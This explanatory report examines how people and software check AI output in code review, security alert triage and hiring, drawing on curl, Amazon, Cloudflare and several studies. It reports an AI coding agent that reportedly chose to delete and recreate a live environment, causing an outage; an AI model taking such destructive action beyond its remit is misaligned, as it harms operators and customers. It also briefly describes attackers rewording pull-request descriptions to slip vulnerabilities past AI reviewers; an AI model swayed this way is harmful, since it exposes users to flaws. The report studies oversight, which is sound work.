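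The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. People review AI-written changes more often than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

Agarwal and colleagues point to another study in which individual reviewers approved more AI-written code and commented less over time. The open-source evidence therefore doesn't show that human review declines wherever AI output grows. One possible reason for the contrast with the company is that its developers had a target for merged changes, while most open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, have no quota and can leave a change waiting.

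### The flood of AI-written vulnerability reports

Maintainers can't always ignore security reports from strangers, because the reported flaw may be real. A bug-bounty programme pays outsiders who find such flaws. The open-source project curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, started one in 2019. The Stack reported that, according to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, the programme led to the discovery of about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000.

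Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026. In his message explaining the decision, he said that curl had received seven submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. ("Slop" commonly means careless AI output.) In its summary of a later talk by Stenberg, *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* puts the ratio of useful to useless reports at less than one in twenty. Some AI-written reports described flaws in functions that did not exist.

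If each report takes two hours to check, a ratio of one useful report in twenty means reviewers spend at least 40 hours for each useful one. The sender may have spent only a few minutes on a report. Stenberg wrote in a blog post, quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, that the submissions "take a serious mental toll to manage" and sometimes take a long time to disprove.

LWN, a news site about open-source software, reported in another article that he had tried milder measures first. He asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI. A few did, but then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Naming them publicly helped somewhat, though not enough.

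Stenberg blames the people sending the reports more than the technology. He knows of over a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections in curl, according to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Rejecting every report written with AI would therefore have left real flaws in the software. The project removed the reward instead. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that bounties give people "too strong incentives" to invent problems, but that it still welcomes valid reports.

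Shilpi Handa, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, says at least one major bug-bounty platform has paused programmes because of a surge in AI-assisted submissions. Cyprus Mail's *AI adoption highlights need for human oversight skills*, which reports Handa's views, doesn't name the platform.

### From code to alerts and decisions about people

A SOC's alert queue is more like curl's inbox than ordinary code review, since most alerts are false alarms and a few matter a great deal. The limit on how much one person can examine closely almost certainly applies there too. But a SOC has fewer ways to reduce the load, because it can't discourage attackers by cancelling a reward or send an alert back to an author for a better explanation. The closest equivalent is to require the AI tool to attach the records behind its verdict before an analyst sees it.

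Overload would also look different in a SOC. Hurried code reviewers can leave a record of approvals without comments, but an AI tool closes alerts without an analyst. Extra alerts would therefore mainly increase the number that nobody opens, and a SOC would notice only if it recorded which closed alerts people had checked.

Lenders face less pressure from volume, because scoring applications faster with AI doesn't create more applicants. Recruiters may face more. If candidates can use AI to produce a tailored application in a minute, recruiters have the same problem as curl's maintainers, because submissions take much less effort to produce than to check. Errors in lending and hiring decisions are also hard to count. A refused applicant may complain, but many won't know that anything went wrong, and the records contain no equivalent of a revert.

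Hurried approvals carry a legal risk in these cases that they don't carry in code review. In He and colleagues' study, the share of human-reviewed pull requests that people approved silently rose from about 56% to about 69%. If a lender's staff confirmed automated refusals in the same way, the lender would find it harder to show that a person was meaningfully involved in each decision. The lender could require reviewers to note which facts they checked, but this would take time, so each reviewer would handle fewer cases.

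## Do staff cuts remove the people who would do the checking?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review thinned out even though the number of reviewers grew. A company that is also cutting staff could have fewer people to share the same work. Critics of AI-related layoffs argue in four steps:

1. AI reduces the labour needed to produce code, reports or alert verdicts.
2. Companies cut staff to turn that saving into money.
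3. Checking AI output takes experienced people, and some of them lose their jobs.
4. The remaining staff therefore check less, or less well.

Any of these steps can fail. AI may save less labour than managers expect, or a company may use the saving to produce more instead of cutting staff. A company that does cut staff may keep its best reviewers.

### Who leaves matters as well as how many

Suppose a team has ten developers, four of them senior. Each developer merges 20 changes a month, and every change needs one review. AI then raises each developer's output to 25 changes. The company can keep all ten developers and get 250 changes a month, or keep eight and still get 200.

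| Invented team | Changes a month | Reviews per person, if everyone reviews | Reviews per senior, if only seniors review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten developers without AI | 200 | 20 | 50 |
| Ten developers with AI | 250 | 25 | 63 |
| Eight with AI, after two juniors leave | 200 | 25 | 50 |
| Eight with AI, after two seniors leave | 200 | 25 | 100 |

If everyone reviews, each person's review load rises by a quarter whether or not the company cuts jobs, because it depends only on how much each developer produces. If only seniors can review, losing two juniors returns the seniors' load to its starting level, while losing two seniors doubles it from that level. Both cuts remove two jobs, so it is hard to judge the effect on checking from the number of layoffs without knowing who left.

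A SOC is more exposed to staff cuts because its analysts don't create the alerts they investigate. With fewer analysts, each has more alerts to handle unless software takes over some of the work. In the queue model, losing one of eight analysts more than tripled the number of alerts waiting.

The experiments with radiologists and programmers did not show clearly how much experience helps people check AI outputs. Knowledge of the company may matter more, as it did with the students' internet tunnels in the university SOC. A junior analyst who has worked at a company for two years may know it better than a senior analyst hired last month.

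### Do companies cut staff because of AI?

Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, nearly half its workforce, and attributed the cuts to productivity gains from AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

Surveys of managers have produced less uniform results. Orgvue surveyed 1,163 senior decision-makers in early 2025. It found that 39% had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55% of those, about a fifth of all respondents, admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it benefits if managers think such decisions need better planning. The mistakes could be anything from losing expertise to handling dismissals badly, so the survey doesn't show that checking suffered. The research firm Gartner found fewer cuts in customer service, where companies often expect AI to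 replace people. Only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders it surveyed in October 2025 had reduced staff because of AI.

Employers' explanations are also unreliable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in June 2025 that the company would need fewer employees because of efficiency gains from AI. When Amazon cut jobs that October, he said the reason was culture, but a separate memo about the layoffs cited the need to adapt to "transformative technology". An outsider can't tell from these statements how many of the jobs AI had replaced.

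In a survey by the security vendor Barracuda, 56% of respondents reported job cuts linked to AI, split evenly between entry-level and higher-level roles, according to Help Net Security's *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (2026). If that is right, companies are losing experienced security staff as well as beginners. But Barracuda asked whether AI had affected security headcount "at all", so a team of 50 that lost one post could count. The article gives no sample size, and Barracuda sells products to the teams it surveyed.

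ISC2 (2025), a non-profit organisation that certifies security professionals, surveyed 16,029 of them in July and August 2025. Of the respondents, 24% reported security layoffs at their organisation in the past year and 36% reported budget cuts, both down one percentage point from 2024. Layoffs were more common at organisations with at least 10,000 staff (32%) than at those with fewer than 100 (17%). These are shares of respondents, so several people may have reported the same layoffs. ISC2 attributes the cuts mainly to economic pressure.

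In the same survey, 72% of respondents agreed that reducing security staff significantly increases the risk of a breach. The respondents know the work, but they have an interest in keeping their jobs, and ISC2 earns money from training and certifying them. Their answers are opinions about risk and don't measure how many breaches followed layoffs.

ISC2 collected these answers before the large layoffs of 2026. CyberSN, a staffing firm, counted 235,786 US security job postings from January to September 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026). But 2025 was an unusually strong year, and the 2026 total was only about 4% below 2024. Postings also don't measure how many people employers hire or dismiss.

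The share of job postings for defence roles, which include the analysts who monitor security controls, fell from 47.1% in 2023 to 41.5% in 2026, according to CyberSN. Total postings also fell, so the number of defence postings must have dropped by at least 12%. The share for governance, risk and compliance roles grew from 9.4% to 14.8%. People in those roles can check whether a company has a review procedure, but most of them don't investigate alerts. CyberSN's figures don't show whether AI caused the shift.

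### Amazon's job cuts and outages

Amazon is the most prominent case, but much of the information comes from internal documents whose interpretation the company disputes. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026. The 57,000 in the title of Stanciuc (2026), *Amazon's 57,000 job cuts and the toll on those left*, matches these cuts plus the 27,000 from 2022 and 2023, before AI coding agents were widely used. During the recent cuts, Amazon was also encouraging its developers to use Kiro, its AI coding tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers set a goal of 80% weekly use.

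In December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. Anonymous employees told the Financial Times that the AI coding tool Kiro had been working autonomously and chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in response to a problem, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. Amazon said the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions. It also said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about it. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

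Both accounts could be true. The agent may have chosen a destructive step, and the wrong permissions may have let it go ahead. Either way, the missing safeguard was a gate, as in the Replit case, and neither account mentions a reviewer who had lost their job. *Last Week in AWS's 2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, an opinion piece, objects that mandatory peer review requires the people Amazon has been laying off. That may be so, but most of the October cuts were middle managers, who may have reviewed few technical changes.

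The outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026 were far more costly. Four serious incidents occurred within a week, one of which prevented shoppers from checking out for about six hours. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, repeats details of two outages from internal documents that Business Insider obtained:

- On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The incident led to about 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI tool Q was one of the causes.
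- On 5 March, an outage led to 6.3 million lost orders. Someone had released a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

The second outage caused more than 50 times as many lost orders as the first. The immediate cause was that someone bypassed a check, which can happen in a fully staffed team. Overworked engineers may be more likely to take such shortcuts, but the reports don't explain why this person bypassed the check.

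In a public correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting one engineer's mistake have such a wide effect. But its account still describes a failure to validate an AI output, because the engineer acted on the tool's advice without discovering that the wiki was out of date.

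There is little evidence that the layoffs contributed to the outages. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes a long-serving employee who told the Financial Times that workloads were increasing and problems were piling up. This supports the claim that some staff were under pressure, but one person's experience can't show what caused the outages. A better test would compare teams that lost many engineers with teams that lost few, to see whether incidents increased more in the first group. None of these reports includes such a comparison.

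Accounts also conflict over what Amazon did next. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change, a rule The Decoder describes in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon told Fortune it had no such requirement.

The documents Business Insider obtained describe a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical retail systems. Engineers had to get two people to review a change and document it before release. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports this measure alongside Amazon's denial of the sign-off rule. The reset is compatible with that denial because it applied to critical changes whether or not an engineer had used AI.

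The two rules would also need different staff. Senior approval puts all the extra work on the people in the last column of the invented team's table. Requiring two reviewers spreads the work more widely, but it doubles the number of reviews for those systems if one reviewer was enough before. Either way, Amazon would need more review time after cutting 30,000 jobs.

In October, Terkowitz (2026) published a later memo from the company in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" measures of engineers' work and warns that they could increase costs and complexity if managers use them as targets. It also says these measures still correlate well with the results that matter, and it urges engineers to make AI part of their daily work.

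### Cloudflare's reasons for cutting jobs

Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, announced in May 2026 that it would cut more than 1,100 jobs. Its founders, Prince and Zatlyn, explained the decision in an email to staff, which they published as *Building for the future*. They wrote that the company's use of AI had grown by more than 600% in three months, and that employees in engineering, finance, marketing and other departments were running thousands of AI agent sessions a day. They said they were rethinking every process, team and role, and denied that the layoffs were meant to cut costs or were a judgement on individual performance.

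The email supports the second step of the critics' argument, because it ties the layoffs directly to AI, but it provides little evidence for the other steps. A sixfold or sevenfold increase in AI use doesn't show how much labour the company saved, and the founders didn't say how many of the departing employees had reviewed code or investigated alerts. Cloudflare also sells AI tools, so it gains from presenting its own workforce as proof of what those tools can do.

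The announcement doesn't show that checking at Cloudflare became weaker. The company could settle the question by publishing the kinds of records that He and colleagues used, such as changes per reviewer and the share of changes approved without comment, for the months before and after the layoffs.

### Using the saved time for checking

A company can also keep its staff and give them more time to check. Suppose the invented SOC has eight analysts, who together have 48 hours a day for alerts and spend 36 of them on escalated ones. It buys an AI assistant that cuts the time for each investigation by 17%, the figure from Casoria and colleagues' model. The same escalations now take about 30 hours, which frees about six hours a day, as much time as one analyst has for alerts.

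If the SOC lets one analyst go, the other seven are busy 71% of the time, down from 75%. The queue gets slightly shorter, so the manager sees no harm from the cut. If the SOC keeps the analyst, she can spend the six hours checking about 120 closed alerts a day. With a ranking as good as the one Uetz and colleagues tested, and the same optimistic assumptions as before, she would find about one missed attack a day. Finding each attack would cost roughly $440, including the time spent on false flags, compared with about $4,500 when the SOC checks every closed alert.

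If the SOC cuts the analyst, it will still have nobody looking for the attacks it wasn't looking for before it bought the assistant. The SOC's ordinary statistics therefore don't show the harm done by the cut.

Some evidence suggests that AI saves security teams time. In ISC2's survey, 63% of respondents whose teams used AI security tools reported a significant boost to productivity. These are self-reports, and ISC2 doesn't say whether the teams spent the saved time on checking. Many may have needed it for other work, since 47% of all respondents often felt overwhelmed by their workload. ITPro's *‘Rising threats and under-resourcing for cybersecurity is taking a toll’* reports that 56% of European respondents to a 2026 survey by ISACA, another professional body that sells certifications, said their organisation was understaffed.

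AI may also leave people with less time for careful checking. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software. After workers adopted AI tools, they spent more than twice as long on email and messaging, and their uninterrupted work time fell by 9%. The analysis covered office work in general, and other changes at the companies may have contributed.

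### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Even a company that keeps all its reviewers may find that they gradually become worse at checking. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate work because they consider operators unreliable, but leave those operators with the tasks that can't be automated. The operators must monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over is often harder than the original job because conditions are unusual.

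Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this badly. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, so an expert operator who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when it fails. People also recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. And they learn good strategies by trying them and seeing the results, which they can't do if the machine makes all the decisions.

A company may install a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person or take more information into account. The person monitoring it then can't follow each decision as it happens, and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. An analyst who receives a finished verdict based on 40 log searches is in much the same position.

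Bainbridge also warned that the first people to oversee an automated system benefit from having done the work by hand. Their successors won't have that experience. A company could therefore test its reviewers today, find that they catch most errors, and be wrong to expect the same result in ten years.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Neither is a complete solution, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely practise on real failures. She based her argument on existing research and didn't report an experiment of her own.

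### Recent evidence of skill loss

Newer studies support parts of her argument. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI arrived, but in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

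Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose skill, so something else may have caused part of the drop. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. Or the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention when working without the AI.

A randomised experiment offers better evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Developers with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and correcting errors in code), which is close to what a reviewer does. Some developers who used AI still scored well, particularly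 those who asked it for explanations. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much either group would have learned over a year.

Neither study involved security analysts. Gartner predicts that by 2030, basic analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams because the teams depend too much on automation and AI. A company could check whether this is happening to its own analysts by testing them periodically without AI, as the EDPS suggests, and comparing their results over time.

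### Where future reviewers come from

Tier 1 alert triage is the work AI tools take over most easily, and it is also where many analysts learn the job. If companies stop hiring beginners, they may save money for several years before they run short of experienced reviewers.

Suppose a company has 20 senior reviewers. Two leave in a typical year, and two juniors who have finished four years of training replace them. The company then stops hiring juniors. It still has 20 seniors four years later because it keeps promoting the juniors it already has. In the fifth year, the number falls to 18, and the company notices and starts hiring again. The new recruits won't be ready until the ninth year. If a tenth of the remaining seniors leave each year, the company will have only about 13 by then.

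The company could hire experienced people from elsewhere, but this works less well if its competitors have also stopped training juniors. Laying off its juniors would make the shortage start sooner, since nobody would be ready to replace the first seniors who leave.

Data on junior security jobs are limited. Barracuda's even split between entry-level and higher-level cuts doesn't suggest that companies are sparing beginners or show that beginners are worse off than others. In a 2025 ISC2 survey of 436 security professionals, 52% expected AI to reduce the need for entry-level staff, while 31% expected it to create new junior roles or increase demand. These figures measure expectations rather than actual jobs. In October 2026, ISC2 launched a coalition to map the future of AI security careers (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*).

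Security teams also recruit from other sources. In ISC2's larger survey, 56% of respondents had entered the field from IT jobs, and only 3% through internships or apprenticeships. Someone who has run a company's servers for five years already knows what normal activity on them looks like. Among respondents aged 21 to 29, only 38% had come from IT jobs, and this route will shrink if AI reduces junior hiring in IT.

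A company can use checking as training. In the invented SOC, trainees could investigate a random sample of closed alerts and record their own verdicts before seeing the AI tool's. They would practise on real data, and the SOC would get an independent check on the tool. But trainees will miss attacks that an experienced analyst would catch, so the company would have to keep enough senior analysts to recheck some of their work.

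## Can software or another AI system do the checking?

Software can check every AI output, which a team of six analysts can't. Ordinary programs do this well when somebody can specify in advance what a correct output looks like. A second AI system can look for less predictable errors, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

### Checks that need no AI

| Check | What it catches or prevents | What it can't catch |
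|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Behaviour that differs from what the test's author expected | Problems nobody thought to test for |
| Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns in code | Code that breaks a rule nobody gave the scanner |
| Permission limits | Actions outside the AI system's job | Wrong actions within its job |
| Comparison with source records | Invented facts, quotations and references | Omissions, and genuine records that the AI system misread |

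An automated test runs a program with chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. To find a missing permission check, a test could log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice and check that the program refuses. If nobody writes that test, a program with the flaw can pass all the others.

AI systems can also write tests, but some developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that these tests could check almost nothing or fit the existing code too closely. An AI system that misunderstands a refund rule may put the same mistake into both the code and its test. Even so, developers in the survey reported fewer problems with testing than before AI, perhaps because more changes now come with tests.

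Static analysers, such as the Semgrep scanner, examine code without running it. They can find places where a program puts a user's text straight into a database command, which could let an attacker control the database. But they can't check that only managers may approve refunds unless someone writes a rule for it. Liu and Gao cite research showing that static analysers miss many real bugs, and that false alarms are a main reason developers ignore them.

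Permission limits reduce the harm an error can do, though they don't detect errors. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, however badly it misreads an instruction. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, warns that many developers let coding agents act without asking and with the developer's full permissions. Limits work less well in alert triage, because a tool that must be able to close harmless alerts can also close alerts about real attacks.

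Comparing the output with its source records could have exposed the web domain that the university SOC's assistant invented. The same check would probably have missed the assistant's mistake about malware, because the page it cited was real.

### How much a second AI system helps

Suppose two AI systems each miss a share p of attacks, and an analyst sees every alert that either of them escalates. An attack gets through only if both systems miss it. If their misses are independent, the chance of this is p². If they tend to miss the same attacks, it is

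p² + r·p(1 − p),

where r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one system's miss says nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same attacks. The second term is the covariance of the misses, which measures how much more often they coincide than they would by chance.

If each system misses 10% of attacks (p = 10%) and their misses are independent, both miss the same attack 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The table applies this calculation to the invented SOC, assuming that the second tool has the same error rates as the first and that their false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

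| Correlation | Attacks both tools miss | Missed attacks a day | Alerts escalated a day | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2 | 396 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.1 | 306 | 51 |
| 1 | 10% | 2 | 216 | 36 |

The second tool raises its own false alarms, so the SOC needs up to five more analysts a day. The SOC could instead escalate only the alerts that both tools flag, but two independent tools would then miss 19% of attacks, almost twice as many as one tool alone.

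A company can estimate the correlation between the two systems' misses by testing both on the same known attacks. If each misses 5 of 50 attacks, including 3 that both miss, the correlation is (0.06 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.56. This estimate is rough because there are so few misses, but it is more useful than a vendor's assurance that the second system is independent.

### Can an AI agent correct its own verdicts?

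Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that replays recorded network activity and lets AI agents search the logs before they decide whether to close or escalate an alert. They tested five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the same 1,247 alerts.

| Design | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Makes a few searches and decides | 40.4% |
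| Step by step | Uses each result to choose the next search | 51.6% |
| Voting | Investigates three times and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
| Self-review | Reviews and revises its own verdict | 51.1% |
| Question-based check | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises its verdict | 70.2% |

(The study's counts imply the figures for the step-by-step and self-review designs.)

The simplest design missed the fewest attacks. The question-based check processed more than six times as much text per alert and did worst.

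Both forms of self-checking spoiled more verdicts than they corrected. Self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts and spoiled 79 correct ones, mostly by escalating alerts that the agent had been about to close. False alarms rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of the 95 verdicts that self-review changed, the agent had found no new records and had only reinterpreted what it already knew. The question-based check corrected 25 verdicts and spoiled 132. It changed 79 verdicts from escalate to close and 78 from close to escalate. The number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67, and the study's scores imply that false alarms rose from about 16 to about 69.

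The five designs also tended to miss the same attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 26 got past all five, compared with about 9 if their misses had been independent. A SOC that escalated every alert flagged by any of the five would have caught the other 199 (88%), but its analysts would have had to investigate 27% of all alerts.

A simple rule that needs no AI could block an agent from closing an alert when none of its searches returned any records. Across the five designs, this rule would have sent analysts 211 of the 602 attacks that the agents missed, along with 937 harmless alerts that the agents had closed correctly. In a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer, a far higher proportion of the alerts sent to analysts under this rule would be harmless.

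### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system that divides the work among several agents. An investigator decides what to search for, and ordinary software runs the searches and records the results. The investigator must commit to a verdict and cite its evidence. A challenger then looks for contradictions or missing evidence without seeing the investigator's private reasoning. A judge then decides or asks for another round of searches. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it.

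AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the total, and 12 of those were false alarms. The share escalated would probably be much lower in ordinary work, because 18% of the alerts in the benchmark were attacks. At the same error rates, the invented SOC would have about 43 escalations a day instead of 216. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, so 2,000 alerts would cost about $220 a day, less than the cost of four hours of an analyst's time.

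The challenger and judge may not be the reason the system caught more attacks. The judge overturned the investigator's verdict on 31 alerts. Each time it correctly dismissed a false alarm, and it never caught an attack that the investigator had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone caught 50, and the full system also caught 50.

The investigator's method is a more likely explanation. The investigator treats a search that finds nothing as a gap in the evidence, and AIDA made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. But the researchers didn't test these changes separately.

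AIDA may miss more than 3.1% of attacks elsewhere for other reasons. The researchers built both the system and the benchmark, and they adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. All but five of the attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of scanning, and AIDA missed four of those five. Five alerts are too few for a reliable miss rate, but they give no reason to expect good results on quieter attacks.

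The researchers also tested AIDA, but not the five common designs, on a second scenario with 337 alerts, where it missed one of 20 attacks. The investigator had searched for a web address that appeared only once in a longer scan, so it found only the original alert. The challenger and judge then accepted the same incomplete evidence. Checks that rely on the same search aren't independent, even if each one reasons separately.

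AIDA's performance also depends on the underlying model. In the smaller test, it did equally well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, but caught only 9% of attacks with Llama 3.1 8B. A company that changes the model therefore needs to test the whole system again.

### AI code auditors that trust reassuring tools

A second system is also less independent if it reads the first one's conclusions. Liu and Gao tested this with AI code auditors, using a static analyser they wrote for the experiment. For each risky operation, the analyser listed the safety checks it found and those that seemed to be missing. Its false assurances made real vulnerabilities harder to find, but its false alarms did not.

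The models seem to have accepted the false assurances mainly because they didn't check them. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

This difference appeared in models from more than one vendor. Liu and Gao predicted it for seven models they had not yet tested, and six showed it.

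True notes also helped little. For the two models tested with the full set, accuracy rose by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. So a company can't assume that adding a static analyser's findings to an AI reviewer's instructions will improve the review.

Changing the instructions didn't reliably solve the problem either. When the researchers reworded the assurances as claims to verify, detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On new code, detection with the same wording rose only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could again be due to chance. A company that tries several prompts and keeps the best should therefore test that one on new examples.

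Verifying each claim in a separate step worked better for deepseek-chat, especially when the auditor could see which claims the code contradicted. But that step also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so it would be risky to let such a step delete warnings before anyone else sees them.

The experiment covered single C and C++ functions, and the researchers invented the false notes, so it doesn't show how often real tools mislead AI reviewers. It does suggest that a second AI system should examine the code before it sees another tool's assurances.

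### Cloudflare's AI code reviewers

Cloudflare uses AI reviewers throughout its software development. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), up to seven specialised agents examine each change for problems such as security flaws, slow code and poor documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate and doubtful findings, then approves or blocks the change. The system sorts changes into three tiers.

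| Tier | Which changes | Agents | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines | 2 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines | 4 | $0.67 |
| Full | More than 100 lines, more than 50 files, or any security-sensitive file | 7 or more | $1.68 |

The tiers save money on typo fixes, but a small change can still be unsafe. The system recognises security-sensitive files by their names and locations, such as a folder called "auth". If a developer accidentally removed a permission check from an ordinary invoice file in a three-line edit, then under the published rules the change would go to one general reviewer and the coordinator, with no security specialist.

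All the published results come from Cloudflare itself. In the 30 days to 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19, about as much as 70 seconds of an analyst's time in the invented SOC. The agents reported 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. The security agent reported 11,985 of these and rated 484 of its findings as critical.

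These figures show that the system is fast and cheap, but not how many flaws it misses. Cloudflare also doesn't report how many of the findings were correct. Engineers overrode the system on only 0.6% of changes. They may have agreed with it, or it may seldom have blocked their changes, because Cloudflare designed it to favour approval and a change with a single warning can still pass.

The seven agents also aren't seven independent checks. The documentation agent doesn't check for permission errors, so it is unlikely to catch one that the security agent misses. Cloudflare could measure the miss rate by planting known flaws in test changes, as a SOC can by planting attacks.

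Cloudflare doesn't present the system as a replacement for human review. It writes that AI reviewers often struggle to judge whether a change suits the overall design, whether it will break other systems, and whether two processes running at once could interfere with each other.

### Should people stop reviewing code?

Some companies want to replace human review. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has built a largely automated process for developing software. According to Newman and colleagues, its instructions to AI agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

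Newman and colleagues contrast this with guidelines from OWASP and Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux. They report that both require human review of every pull request. Debian's rule is narrower than that. In August 2026, its developers voted on proposals that ranged from banning AI-assisted contributions to allowing them with conditions. Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* reports that they chose the option "Responsible Use of Generative AI".

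Under that option in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors should understand, review and test AI-assisted work before they submit it, but a second person doesn't have to review it. Guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, is stricter. Defra requires a second reviewer for security-critical code and tells developers to keep a human approval step before AI output merges code or runs a command.

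The first argument for removing human reviewers is that they often review poorly. Developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment found only half of the planted flaws, and people at the company that He and colleagues studied approved many changes without comment. Spending an hour writing a good test may also protect a company better than spending it reading one change, because the test runs on every later change too. Finally, a company without human reviewers can't use them as an excuse for weak tests.

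But even a mediocre human reviewer can help if their mistakes differ from the AI system's. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of flaws. Adding a second AI reviewer with the same miss rate, whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, reduces the share of flaws missed to 5.5%. Adding a person who misses half of all flaws, but independently of the AI reviewer, reduces it to 5%. The person helps this much only if they review the code before reading the AI system's comments. In Tufano and colleagues' study, developers who started from GPT-4's review found hardly any of the planted flaws it had missed.

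Attackers are another reason to keep people involved. Someone who submits malicious code can keep rewording its description until an AI reviewer approves it. Liu and Gao cite an experiment in which researchers used this approach to hide 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems. But they also cite a test in which misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models. Cloudflare removes any text in a description that imitates its system's own formatting, but Defra warns that nobody can fully prevent hidden instructions from influencing an AI system.

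People also learn how a system works by reviewing it. If nobody has read the code, a company may struggle to repair it when its AI tools fail or the vendor withdraws a model.

Newman and colleagues note that much of this debate relies on vendors' claims and anecdotes. A company could get better evidence by planting flaws in copies of its own code changes and comparing how many AI review misses on its own with how many are missed when an independent human also reviews the code. Until then, automatic approval is safest to try on code that has good test coverage and can be rolled back quickly. Login and payment code is a poor place to start, because an attacker may exploit a flaw before the company finds it.

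### Who answers for a merged error?

An AI reviewer can't compensate a customer or lose its job. If it approves a flaw that exposes customer data, the company still has to answer to its customers and regulators, whether or not a person read the code. It is harder to decide who inside the company should be responsible.

Debian makes the contributor responsible, which is reasonable if the contributor has time to understand the change and is free to withhold it. It is less reasonable for a developer who must merge 40 AI-written changes a month to meet a target. In that case, the manager who set the target shares the responsibility.

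A company that merges code automatically can't assign each change to a reviewer, but it can make a named person responsible for the process. That person would decide which changes need no human review, see how many planted flaws the checks miss, and have the authority to stop automatic merging. Without that information and authority, they would only take the blame, as Green argues happens with human oversight of government algorithms.

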